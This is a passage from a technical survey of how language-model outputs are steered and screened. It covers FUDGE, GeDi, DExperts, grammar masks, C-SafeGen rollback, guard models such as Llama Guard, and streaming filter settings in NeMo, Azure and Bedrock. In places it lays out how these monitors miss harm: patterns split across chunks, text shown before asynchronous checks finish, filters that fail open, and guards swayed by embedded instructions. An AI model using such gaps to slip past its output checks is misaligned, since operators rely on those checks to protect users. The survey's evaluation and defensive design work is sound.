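|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The products add up to 0.41, which is P(S | h), the chance that the unsteered model would finish safely from this point. A perfect check that can only stop answers would therefore have to stop 59 per cent of them. With perfect estimates, the FUDGE rule would stop none and would produce each safe answer as often as it occurs among the unsteered model's safe answers.

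The classifier has to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have the desired attribute. Yang and Klein trained it by giving every prefix of a training text the label of the whole text. They tested FUDGE on poetry, topic control and the formality of translations rather than on safety. In the poetry test, it had to complete a rhyming couplet with a line of exactly ten syllables. In one example, the first line ended in "fear", and FUDGE could have used the rhyme "clear" after seven syllables of the second line. It wrote "pretty" first, so that "clear" fell on the tenth syllable. On 154 opening lines from Shakespeare's sonnets, FUDGE met the rules for metre, rhyme and sentence ending 44 per cent of the time. A fine-tuned model met them 21 per cent of the time, and PPLM and plain GPT-2 never did. Shakespeare's own lines scored only 45 per cent, which suggests that the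 automatic rules were narrow.

FUDGE's weakness is the number of estimates it needs. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 entries, like Qwen3's, a 400-token answer would require some 60 million estimates. Yang and Klein scored only the 200 most likely candidates at each step, which would reduce this to 80,000. They acknowledge that the method can't guarantee the desired property, because the classifier makes mistakes and the shortcut leaves out most of the vocabulary.

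*GeDi*, published a few months before FUDGE, gets all the estimates much more cheaply. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, trained a small language model on labelled comments, with a code in front of each text that marked it as toxic or clean. During generation the small model runs twice per step, once with each code. Each run produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If both classes are equally common, Bayes' theorem turns these into a classification of the text with any candidate added:

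P(clean | text) = P(text | clean) / (P(text | clean) + P(text | toxic))

Two passes of the small model thus replace tens of thousands of classifier runs. When a model with 345 million weights guided GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion, generation took 0.095 seconds per token instead of 0.060. PPLM took 3.1 seconds per token. The average toxicity score from human raters fell from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale of 1 to 3, with no loss of linguistic quality.

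In *DExperts*, Liu and colleagues used two small models, an "expert" fine-tuned on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on toxic ones. With z for the main model's logits, z⁺ and z⁻ for those of the two small models, and α for the strength of the steering, the new logits are:

z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

The difference measures how much a token shifts the odds between clean and toxic text. If the small models' scores matched the safety estimates in the table above, the setting Liu and colleagues used, α = 2, would give candidate B a probability of about 94 per cent instead of 66. This is much stronger steering than applying Bayes' theorem would give. To keep the output fluent, DExperts first discards the tokens outside the main model's top-p set, so the small models can't promote an unlikely token.

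Liu and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 Large. They took 10,000 harmless prompts (1,000 for PPLM, because it was slow), generated 25 continuations of each, and counted the prompts for which an automatic classifier rated at least one continuation toxic. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to another language model, and lower values usually mean more fluent text.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation of up to 20 tokens |
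|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 | 25.4 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.28 |
| DExperts, large guides | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.33 |

PPLM had almost no effect here, although it had worked against the optimised strings. The tests used different models, prompts and classifiers, so it is hard to say why. DExperts also had a smaller advantage when people judged it. In pairwise comparisons, raters found its text less toxic than GPT-2's only 10 percentage points more often than they found it more toxic. This may be partly because they compared single continuations, and most of GPT-2's are harmless.

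An anti-expert trained for three minutes on about 650 toxic comments was enough to match GeDi. Liu and colleagues also steered a small version of GPT-3 without access to its weights or activations. They used OpenAI's API, which at the time returned the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens, and reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5 to 11.1 per cent.

### Masks that enforce a format

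If a rule concerns only the form of the text, the software doesn't need to estimate anything. In grammar-constrained decoding, a parser follows the text as the model writes it and works out which tokens a formal grammar allows next. The software sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity. For simple patterns, the parser can be a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. For nested formats such as JSON, a standard format for structured data, it also needs a stack to track open brackets. *XGrammar*, a widely used engine, works this way, according to *XGrammar-2* (2026). It calculates in advance which tokens are always valid or always invalid in a given state, so during generation it only needs to check tokens whose validity depends on context.

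The parser works with the characters inside each token. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) defines the mask by the bytes a token would add to the text. An automaton that works this way can therefore block "stupid" however the tokeniser splits the word, which logit bias can't do.

A mask guarantees very little about the meaning of the output. If the engine is exact, every completed output conforms to the grammar, but *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that generation may not finish and the result may be wrong. For example, a grammar can require a medical record to have a numeric "dose" field, but that dose could still be lethal. A text field could also contain instructions for making a weapon.

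Masking also distorts the probabilities of the outputs it allows. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a model that writes five digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The grammar accepts 00000 and any string that starts with 1, 17 strings in total. The model assigns them equal probability, so each should have a probability of 1/17 among the valid strings. With masking, the first digit is 0 half the time, because both digits are valid. After a 0, the mask allows only more zeros, so 00000 has probability 1/2 and each of the other 16 strings has probability 1/32.

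The mask checks whether a token is allowed now, but not how likely the model is to reach a valid ending after it. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives the general formula. Masking multiplies the original probability of a complete answer by ∏ₜ 1/α_t, where α_t is the share of probability on valid tokens at step t. For 00000, α_t is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at the other four, so its probability rises sixteenfold, from 1/32 to 1/2. The mask blocks nothing after a first 1, so each string starting with 1 stays at 1/32.

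The correction is the FUDGE rule with "valid" in place of "safe". A random continuation after an initial 0 is valid one time in 16, while every continuation after a 1 is valid. Multiplying the equal starting probabilities by 1/16 and 1 gives the correct split of 1/17 to 16/17. In practice, nobody can calculate these chances exactly for a real language model. Some methods estimate them by generating many samples, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that a leading one, ASAp, can need thousands before it begins to converge. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues accept some distortion in return for less computation.

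Özgü and colleagues instead train a very small model, SHIM, to use the parser's state and the candidate token to estimate the chance of a valid ending. They train it for each grammar on 1,000 unconstrained outputs of the language model and leave the language model itself unchanged. By a standard measure of the difference between distributions, SHIM's output was on average four to five times closer to the correct distribution than plain masking's, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. ASAp was up to 20 times slower than masking.

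### Where the program plugs in

The program that changes the scores is called a logits processor. According to vLLM's *Logits Processors*, it runs between the forward pass and sampling in vLLM. It receives a table of logits with a row for each request in the batch and a column for each vocabulary entry, changes some rows, and returns the table. A host can write its own processors, but according to vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors*, the engine loads them at start-up and can't add or replace them while it is running. A request can carry its own settings, so a host can apply a processor to only some users. With speculative decoding, a request has one row per drafted token, and the processor has to account for this.

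If prefill and decode run on separate machines, NVIDIA's Dynamo activates the processor only on the decode side.

Batching makes slow processors a bigger problem. If a host applied FUDGE to 64 requests at once and scored 200 candidates for each, the classifier would have to produce 12,800 estimates before any user could get another token. Even if only one request used the classifier, the others in its batch would probably have to wait, because the engine samples for the whole batch together.

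Format masks are now fast enough for routine use, at least with simple grammars. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a JSON constraint on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with a recent version of vLLM. Generation slowed by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.27, whereas the preregistered prediction was that speed would fall by at least half in larger batches. Masks for programming languages can take much longer to compute. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports that XGrammar took up to 0.65 seconds for a single mask, many times longer than a typical decode step. The paper's own method was up to 700 times faster than the best existing one on complex grammars.

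### C-SafeGen and going back a claim

A safety estimate for every candidate token is expensive and often unreliable, since a single token says little. Kang, Chen and Li, in *C-SafeGen*, check less often. Their system lets the model write a whole claim, roughly a sentence, and rewrites it if a guard model objects. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The model writes tokens in the normal way. When a full stop or a line break becomes sufficiently probable and the current claim has reached a minimum length, the algorithm treats the claim as complete.
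2. The guard model scores the prompt and the answer so far. The algorithm flags the claim if the score for "safe" does not exceed the highest score for any harmful category by a set margin.
3. After a flag, the algorithm deletes the claim, goes back to the end of the previous one and lets the model try again. The guard keeps its own KV cache for the accepted text, so it only has to process the new claim.
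4. If the algorithm has spent too many tokens without getting further, it disturbs the model's KV cache, for example with random noise, to make a different continuation more likely.

The first three steps don't change the model's computation, but the fourth alters its activations. A streaming service would have to hold back each claim until the guard accepts it, or a reader could see a claim that the algorithm later deletes.

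C-SafeGen also comes with a statistical certificate. The operator fixes the settings, runs the system on a set of calibration prompts, and averages the probability of harm that the guard assigns to the answers. Standard inequalities then give an upper bound on the true average. For example, at 95 per cent confidence, an observed average of 5 per cent gives a bound of about 12 per cent with 100 prompts and about 7 per cent with 1,000. A second result lets the operator test many settings and select those that keep the risk below a chosen level, with a correction for the number of tests.

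The bound applies only to prompts drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set, and an attacker can use other prompts. It also covers only the average risk, so a single answer can be much worse. Most importantly, the risk is measured by the guard's own score. If the guard consistently scores some kind of harmful answer as safe, the algorithm lets it through and the certificate counts it as safe. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound depends on the guard and that new attacks are a problem.

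They also state a theorem that, if a flagged claim always makes the whole answer unsafe, going back and trying again without the noise produces each safe answer in proportion to its original probability. The five-digit example shows that this is wrong. Treat each digit as a claim, and let the guard flag any string that starts with 0 and later contains a 1. The guard accepts an initial 0, which occurs half the time. From then on the algorithm deletes every 1 and redraws only that digit, so 00000 again appears with probability 1/2 instead of 1/17. The error in the proof is an extra factor, one minus the probability of a flag, that cancels the effect of the redrawing. The certificate doesn't depend on the theorem, because it is based on measured answers.

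Kang and colleagues tested C-SafeGen on two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, with added strings optimised to break the model's defences. It had the lowest measured risk of the six approaches compared, which included safety reminders in the prompt and SafeDecoding, a 2024 method that adjusts token probabilities. Generating ten complete answers and keeping the safest took more than 40 seconds per request and left a higher risk. C-SafeGen took about seven seconds, or less than five with the guard's cache. Because the guard's score defines the risk, these results show that C-SafeGen does well by that score, and the improvement by human standards may be smaller.

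### Why large services mostly stop the answer

Anthropic's and Amazon's documented safety checks block or cut off text rather than steer it. The experiments above don't show why, but they make some explanations more plausible than others.

Speed alone seems a weak reason. Serving engines already change logits at every step to enforce JSON, and GeDi's guide added less than 60 per cent to the time per token. A small guide attached to a much larger model should add an even smaller percentage.

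Maintenance is probably a bigger obstacle. FUDGE and GeDi require a guide with the same tokeniser as the main model, so a new tokeniser means training a new guide. A guard model that reads text works with any main model.

A guide's mistakes are also harder to notice than a check's. When a check wrongly stops an answer, the customer gets a refusal and can complain or send the request to another model. If a guide wrongly rates candidate A in the worked example as dangerous, A's probability falls from 60 to 15 per cent and the customer receives an ordinary-looking answer. In program code or medical advice, the substitute may be wrong. A format mask has less of this problem, because whether a bracket is allowed has a definite answer.

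Steering is also least reliable for the most dangerous requests. If almost every continuation is harmful, the safety estimates are all close to zero, and the new probabilities depend on the ratios between them. A guide that estimates 2 per cent when the true value is 1 per cent is wrong by only one percentage point, but it doubles that token's weight relative to the others. Such a request may have no useful safe answer anyway, and refusing it takes less computation.

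## Checking whole messages, then pieces of a streamed answer, from 2022

A service must assess an answer's text to decide whether to stop it. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, an early service for assessing text, checks complete messages. A program sends it a text and gets back a score for each category of harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained the classifier behind the endpoint. Five of the classifier's eight categories are broad (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), and the other three cover severe cases such as sexual content involving minors. The labelling rules count "I will kill you" as violence, although the sentence may be unobjectionable in a novel.

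Harmful messages are rare. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04 per cent involved self-harm and 0.017 per cent contained hateful threats. If a check catches 90 per cent of self-harm prompts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of all others, then in 100,000 prompts it will flag 36 of the roughly 40 that involve self-harm and about 1,000 that don't, so only about one flag in 29 will be correct.

Random samples of this traffic also contain too few harmful texts to train on. OpenAI therefore sent human labellers texts that its current classifier scored either highly or close to 0.5. This found up to 22 times as many harmful examples as random sampling. For self-harm, where public data was scarce, the team started with forum posts generated by GPT-3.

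An early version of the classifier rated the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues added 69,000 synthetic sentences that attached the same insults to groups of people and to objects such as a "black blanket". This raised the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. AUPRC averages precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, over all levels of recall, the share of harmful texts that the check flags.

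### Llama Guard and the first output token

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, objected that the available moderation services enforced a fixed policy and did not distinguish between what a user asks and what an assistant answers. Their team at Meta took Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, and trained it to write out a verdict. The usual name for a language model trained to classify text is a guard model. Llama Guard's input has four parts:

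1. An instruction to check either the user's messages or the assistant's.
2. Numbered categories of harm, with a description of what is and isn't acceptable in each.
3. The conversation.
4. The output format, which is "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, after "unsafe", the category codes on the second.

In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant replies, "Go to the zoo, steal one." The right output is "safe" if the instruction is to check the user, but "unsafe" and the code for criminal planning if it is to check the assistant.

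"Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token in Llama 2's vocabulary, so the first output token contains the whole verdict. The software doesn't even have to draw it. One forward pass over the input produces the logits, and the probability of "unsafe" serves as a score:

s = p("unsafe" | instruction, categories, conversation)

Suppose the logit is 4 for "unsafe" and 2 for "safe", and all other tokens have negligible probability. Then s = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e²), or about 0.88. An operator who flags scores above 0.5 would stop this message, but one who flags scores above 0.9 would let it through. The guard needs further decode steps only if the operator wants to know the categories.

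Because the categories are part of the input, an operator can change the policy by editing text. Inan and colleagues had to train the model to respect these edits. In some training examples, they deleted categories the message did not violate. In others, they deleted every category the message violated and changed the correct answer to "safe". The whole collection had only 13,997 labelled prompts and answers, and they used a quarter of it for testing.

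| AUPRC | Meta's test prompts | Meta's test answers | OpenAI's test set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.588 |

The first two columns favor Llama Guard, since the labels follow Meta's own policy and the training data came from the same collection. The other two columns give a fairer comparison. ToxicChat consists of real messages to a public chatbot, and neither system was trained on it. On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard passed the other system, scoring 0.872, when the input also contained two to four examples for each category.

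A guard of this kind has some of the weaknesses of the models it protects. Inan and colleagues warn that instructions in a message could change its verdict, and nearly all the guard's training data was in English.

### When the verdict arrives

A host can run a prompt check at the same time as prefill. A guard of the same size as the main model, running on a second graphics card, would need about as long as the prefill (0.19 seconds in the earlier Llama-3.1-8B example), plus a little time to process its instructions. Its verdict would arrive at about the same time as the first token of the answer, so users with harmless prompts would hardly notice the check. If the guard flags the prompt, the host has wasted one prefill.

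A service can't hide the delay of checking a complete answer in the same way, because the verdict has to wait for the last token. At 50 tokens a second, a 400-token answer takes eight seconds to generate, and the reader would see nothing until the guard had finished as well. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis with NVIDIA, likewise notes that services can often hide the delay of an input check but may have to buffer text for an output check.

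Operators also have to decide what happens if the safety check returns no result. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a 2024 version of its Azure OpenAI documentation, says that a request still completes without filtering if the filter is down or too slow. The response then contains an error message, which Microsoft advises customers to look for. An application that ignores this message would treat an unchecked answer as checked.

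### The leading guard models in 2026

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 guards on six data sets, three of prompts and three of answers. *GLiGuard* (2026) and *RealGuard* (2026) report separate results for answers. All three papers use the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when precision (P) and recall (R) are both high.

| Guard model | Lek and colleagues, prompts and answers | *GLiGuard*, answers | *RealGuard*, answers |
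|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.9 | – | – |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.8 | 82.4 | – |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8 | 84.1 | 81.3 |
| GLiGuard | – | 82.7 | – |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | – | – | 81.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.1 | – | 65.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.8 | – | 64.4 |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is at or near the top in every column, and Meta's later Llama Guards have fallen behind. For prompts alone, PolyGuard-Qwen scores highest in GLiGuard's comparison, at 89.4. GLiGuard is much smaller than its rivals, at roughly 0.3 billion weights judging by the ratios in the paper, and its latency is up to 16.6 times lower.

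Differences of a point or two mean little here because the teams that built LLaDA-Guard and GLiGuard also ran the comparisons, and the results depend heavily on how a team prepares the data. For example, Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 88.6 in the tests by Lek and colleagues and 44.9 in *RealGuard*, on a data set that both papers call SafeRLHF. The two teams presumably used different samples or labels.

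The ranking also depends on which kind of error matters. Lek and colleagues tested the guards on harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito". Llama Guard 3 let 95 per cent of them through, LLaDA-Guard 88, Qwen3Guard 8B 80 and WildGuard 77. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* ranks guards by recall, the share of unsafe content they catch. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen's guard came first with 84 per cent, while some larger models, including the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard, missed up to 75 per cent of the unsafe content. Neither test is enough alone, because a guard could get a perfect score on the first by flagging nothing and on the second by flagging everything. Artificial Analysis concludes that there is no single best guard.

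General-purpose models can also do this work. They took two of the top three places in *Omni-UBench* (2026), a test that covers several kinds of media. The best specialised guard, OmniGuard-7B, scored 67.1 on safety, while the general model Qwen3-Omni-30B scored 87.2. A smaller general model scored 80.3 on safety, largely by flagging harmless material, and had the worst usefulness score.

Models that reason before they answer may be more accurate still. In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons through a written policy supplied with each request. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives the 20-billion-parameter version an F1 of 82.9 on OpenAI's 2022 test set and 79.9 on ToxicChat. Both scores are higher than any Lek and colleagues measured on data sets with the same names, though again the data may have been prepared differently. OpenAI adds that classifiers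 trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still do better, and that the model can be slow and expensive to run.

LLaDA-Guard is the most unusual design in the table. Most guards use the probability of a verdict token as their score. LLaDA-Guard scores the message itself under both labels:

s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

This is the comparison GeDi used to steer GPT-2. LLaDA-Guard estimates the two terms by hiding 15 per cent of the message's tokens and measuring how well the model fills them in, once with the message labelled safe and once with it labelled unsafe. It does this for three random selections of tokens, so each verdict takes six passes. A positive score means "unsafe".

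Its probabilities are also more trustworthy. On average, they differed from the actual accuracy by about 9 percentage points, compared with 14 for Qwen3Guard. An operator who sets a threshold of 0.9 to limit false alarms is relying on content scored 0.9 to be harmful about 90% of the time.

### Delay and exposure in a stream

Most chat services stream their answers because few people want to look at an empty screen for eight seconds. A safety check then has to work on chunks of the answer, and the operator must choose whether to make readers wait for the check or show them text that it may reject.

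Let r be the number of tokens the model writes per second, n the number of tokens in a chunk, and g the time in seconds that the guard needs for a verdict. The clock starts when the model begins to write. If the software holds every chunk until the guard has passed it, the first text appears after

n/r + g seconds.

If the model generates 50 tokens per second (r = 50) and each safety check takes 0.1 seconds (g = 0.1), a 200-token chunk takes 4 seconds to fill, and the first text appears after 4.1 seconds. With 20-token chunks, it appears after 0.5 seconds.

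If the software releases tokens immediately and checks them afterwards, there is no added delay. In the worst case, harmful text begins with the first token of a chunk. The reader receives all n tokens before the guard starts, and another r × g while it works:

n + r × g tokens.

For a 200-token chunk that is 205 tokens, or about 150 words. For a 20-token chunk it is 25. For an answer of 400 tokens, the options compare as follows:

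| Method | First text after | Last text after | Tokens of a flagged passage the reader may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 8.1 s | 8.1 s | 0 |
| Hold 200-token chunks | 4.1 s | 8.1 s | 0 from the flagged chunk |
| Hold 20-token chunks | 0.5 s | 8.1 s | 0 from the flagged chunk |
| Release first, check every 200 | 0.02 s | 8.0 s | about 205 |
| Release first, check every 20 | 0.02 s | 8.0 s | about 25 |

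Holding text back delays the end of the answer by only a tenth of a second, whatever the chunk size. Readers instead notice the wait at the start and the uneven arrival of the text, which comes in blocks four seconds apart when the chunks are large.

The guard also has to finish checking one chunk before the next is full, so g has to be smaller than the chunk time n/r. In the example, a chunk therefore needs more than five tokens. With four, a new chunk is ready every 0.08 seconds but each check takes 0.1, so the queue grows by 0.02 seconds per chunk. After 100 chunks, the last words appear about two seconds after the model has written them. An operator can run several copies of the guard to clear the queue, but each chunk still waits at least g.

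Small chunks work less well in practice than this arithmetic suggests. If the guard reprocesses the whole answer after every 20-token chunk, it processes 4,200 tokens for a 400-token answer instead of 400. It can avoid most of the repeated work by keeping a KV cache, as C-SafeGen's guard does. If it processes only the new chunk, it has to classify about 15 words without context.

The zeros in the table also depend on the guard recognising the harm when the chunk arrives. An answer can begin innocently, and by the time its purpose is clear, the guard can no longer block the text it has let through. Guards trained on complete messages can also overreact to fragments. When Lek and colleagues fed several guards prompts a tenth at a time, the scores often jumped from low to nearly certain at a phrase such as "credit card details", before the sentence was complete. SentGuard and the streaming version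 of Qwen3Guard are attempts to train classifiers for unfinished text.

### NeMo, Azure and Bedrock

NVIDIA's software library NeMo Guardrails exposes most of these choices as settings. An application can pass it a stream of tokens from any provider, according to NVIDIA's *Streaming Responses*, so the checks work with models whose weights the application's developer has never had. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives the defaults:

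- chunk_size is 200, the number of new tokens the software collects before it runs a check.
- context_size is 50, the number of earlier tokens it adds to the next check. The second check therefore covers tokens 151 to 400, although only 201 to 400 are new.
- stream_first is on, so the client receives a chunk before the check runs on it.

Developers must enable streaming with output checks. By default, it then sends each chunk to the user before checking it, to reduce delay. If a check flags a chunk, the stream ends with an error message, but the user already has the text. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* leaves the calling application to handle text that has already been sent. It recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, and warns that chunks of 128 may miss violations that cross a chunk boundary.

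NVIDIA describes stream_first in two slightly different ways. In the article, tokens go to the user as the model writes them, as in the arithmetic above. In the configuration guide's diagram, the buffer fills before its tokens go to the user. The first text would then still take four seconds to appear, and the setting would save only the 0.1 seconds the guard takes. A developer who relies on the setting should measure which happens.

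The guide's "safety-first" example turns stream_first off and uses chunks of 300 tokens with 75 tokens of context. At 50 tokens a second, the first text would appear after 6.1 seconds. The guide's low-latency example keeps stream_first on and uses chunks of 50 tokens, so the user would see about 55 tokens before the first check finishes.

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service instead buffers the answer by default, filters each chunk and releases only what passes. In November 2023 Microsoft introduced the Asynchronous Filter, which sends tokens immediately and filters them in the background. At first customers had to apply for it, because readers might see harmful text that the default mode would have caught. The 2024 documentation still listed it as a preview for approved customers. *Content streaming*, a newer version of Microsoft's guide, lists it as generally available to all customers.

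Microsoft guarantees that the asynchronous filter's signal arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. At three to four characters per token, that is 250 to 330 tokens, or five to seven seconds of writing at the speed assumed above. Microsoft recommends the asynchronous mode for internal tools and writing assistants, and the default mode for public chatbots in regulated industries.

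Microsoft advises customers who choose the faster mode to remove text from the screen when a late signal arrives. Its documentation includes a sample in which a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the model begins to supply them. The filter's first message covers characters 65 to 1056 and reports no hate, violence, sexual content or self-harm. A second message covers the same span, reports protected text and ends the stream, by which time nearly 1,000 characters may be on the screen.

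An application that took the first message as a sign that the text had passed every check would have been wrong. The filter sends a separate number, check_offset, to show how far it has completed all its checks, and in this sample that number never exceeds 65. Deleting the lyrics afterwards removes them from the screen, but the reader may have already read or copied them, and a program that received the stream may have acted on it. The customer also pays for the tokens generated before the stop.

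Amazon Bedrock, like Azure, holds chunks by default. In asynchronous mode, it blocks only the chunks that follow a flag. This mode can't mask sensitive information such as a phone number, because masking replaces text before anyone receives it. In Bedrock's interface for agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) sets the default interval between checks at 50 characters. This is 13 to 17 tokens, so at 50 tokens a second a guard would have about a quarter of a second for each check.

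### Patterns that cross chunk boundaries

NeMo's 50 tokens of context are a compromise. Anything that began earlier is missing from the next check, and a larger overlap only moves the limit. Frost built an exact solution for fixed text patterns into the output filter of Bee, a product of his company HEOSSI.

Each of Frost's rules consists of two patterns, and an answer breaks the rule if it contains both. The two patterns can arrive in different chunks, and a single pattern can be split between chunks. Scanning each new chunk together with the last k characters before it can still miss a pattern that allows any amount of text between an opening word and a closing word on the same line. However large k is, a model can write more than k characters between the two words, so the opening word is no longer in the window when the closing word arrives.

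Rescanning the whole answer after each chunk avoids the problem, but the work grows with the square of the answer's length. Frost instead uses finite automata, like those that enforce simple output formats. After each character, the software updates a record of how far every possible match has progressed. The record stays small however long the answer gets, and the software never rereads earlier text.

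Word endings complicate this. Suppose a pattern matches "color" only as a whole word. When the text so far ends in "color", the match is provisional, because the next chunk may begin with an "s". If a space follows, the match becomes stable and no later text can undo it. A program that permanently recorded every match would wrongly keep this one if the word turned out to be "colors".

Frost's example has a rule that forbids the whole words "color" and "shape" in the same answer. It receives four chunks:

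| New chunk | Text so far | "color" | "shape" | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | "color" | Provisional match | No match | Release |
| "s " | "colors " | No match | No match | Release |
| "color " | "colors color " | Stable match | No match | Release |
| "shape" | "colors color shape" | Stable match | Provisional match | Withhold |

The reader never receives "shape". Frost proves that for every policy in his pattern language, and every way of dividing a text into chunks, the automata make the same decisions as a full rescan up to the first block. He shows by induction over the characters that the stored record always gives the same result as searching the whole text again.

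The theorem compares the two methods on the same chunks. Both would have released the text if the last chunk had been "shapes", but both block "shape" even if an "s" is about to follow. The same answer can therefore pass or fail depending on where the network splits it, so Frost's conclusion that the way upstream software divides the text does not affect the decision is too strong. In Schneider's terms, a text that ends in a provisional match breaks the rule, but one more letter could repair the violation. A filter could avoid the problem by holding such a match until the next character arrives.

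To test the software, Frost generated 10,000 texts, divided each into chunks in ten random ways, and added 1,653 cases that split known violations at every possible character. The texts included near misses, line breaks and unusual characters. For each of the 101,653 cases, he compared a Python version of the automata, a TypeScript version and a full rescan at every chunk boundary, and found no mismatches. A further 100,345 cases, which used published substitute rules because the real ones are secret, also produced none.

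The automata are not always faster. Frost timed both methods in Python on harmless text of 16,384 characters:

| Characters per chunk | Automata | Ordinary regex, full rescan |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.8 ms | 769.5 ms |
| 32 | 31.4 ms | 192.7 ms |
| 64 | 30.2 ms | 96.6 ms |
| 128 | 29.6 ms | 48.4 ms |
| 512 | 29.4 ms | 12.4 ms |

Regex, short for regular expressions, is the pattern search built into most programming languages, and Python's version is highly optimised. With 64-character chunks, it scans 2.1 million characters in total because it starts again from the beginning 256 times. With 512-character chunks, it starts only 32 times and scans 270,000 characters, few enough that its optimised search makes it the faster method. It becomes faster at a chunk size somewhere between 128 and 512 characters.

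Either method is fast enough for a single reader. An answer of 16,384 characters has at least 4,000 tokens and takes more than 80 seconds to generate at 50 tokens a second, so even the slowest result in the table adds only about one per cent to that time. The difference in speed matters more on a server that filters thousands of streams at once.

Frost acknowledges that the production policy's four rules, written for plain ASCII text, miss paraphrases, look-alike letters from other alphabets and anything else outside their patterns. He founded the company that sells the product, and nobody outside it has reproduced the tests. The zero mismatches show that the software blocks exactly what its rules describe, but Frost did not measure how many harmful answers those rules let through.

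## Classifiers trained to judge unfinished answers, from 2025

A guard model can classify complete answers well and still do badly when it reads the same answers sentence by sentence. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several guards both ways on StreamSafe, their own collection of conversations in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the first test, each guard gave one verdict on the complete text. In the second, it gave a verdict after every sentence, and a safe text counted as a false alarm if the guard flagged it at any point.

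| Guard | F1 on complete texts | Safe texts flagged at some point |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 95.4 | 45.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 95.3 | 45.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 91.8 | 59.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 91.0 | 27.1% |

These guards were trained on finished texts, so they treat an answer that has just mentioned a danger as if it ended there. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model with no special training for the task, flagged only 7.4 per cent of the safe texts. But it was slow to flag the harmful ones, catching 31 per cent within two sentences, compared with 62 per cent for WildGuard.

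The obvious remedy is to train a guard on unfinished answers, but most safety data sets have only one label per answer, which doesn't show where the harm begins. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, adds that such labels are no use for testing either, because they don't show whether a guard flagged the answer only once the harm started. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues object in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) to the workaround of copying the answer's label to each of its tokens, because this labels words like "I" and "The" unsafe whenever a harmful answer starts with them.

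### How false alarms add up

A guard that judges every token has many chances to be wrong. Let ε be the probability that it wrongly flags a harmless token, and suppose for the moment that its errors are independent. In a harmless answer of n tokens, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 in 100,000, the guard wrongly stops about 1 per cent of 1,000-token answers. At 32,768 tokens, the length Qwen recommends allowing for, it wrongly stops 28 per cent.

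These figures are only a guide, because real errors are not independent. A guard that misjudges one word in an article about overdoses will probably misjudge the next few as well, so its errors cluster in fewer answers. No matter how the errors are related, the chance of a false alarm can't exceed n × ε, which is 1 per cent in the first example.

Clustering also weakens the simplest defence, which is to stop an answer only after two flagged tokens in a row. If errors were independent, this rule would cut the chance of a false alarm at any given position from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion. But if half of all false flags are immediately followed by another, it removes only half of the false alarms.

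### Labels for single words

In June 2025, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, presented the Streaming Content Monitor, or SCM, a classifier that reads an answer token by token. To train it they built FineHarm, a set of about 29,000 prompts and answers with a label for every word:

1. They collected about 43,600 answers from an existing data set and from a version of Llama without safety training. Three moderation systems voted on whether each of the new answers was harmful.
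2. A language model split every answer into sentences and labelled each sentence.
3. They discarded answers whose labels conflicted, meaning harmful answers without a harmful sentence and harmless answers with one.
4. In each harmful sentence, a program identified the parts of speech and labelled content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, as harmful. All other words counted as harmless.

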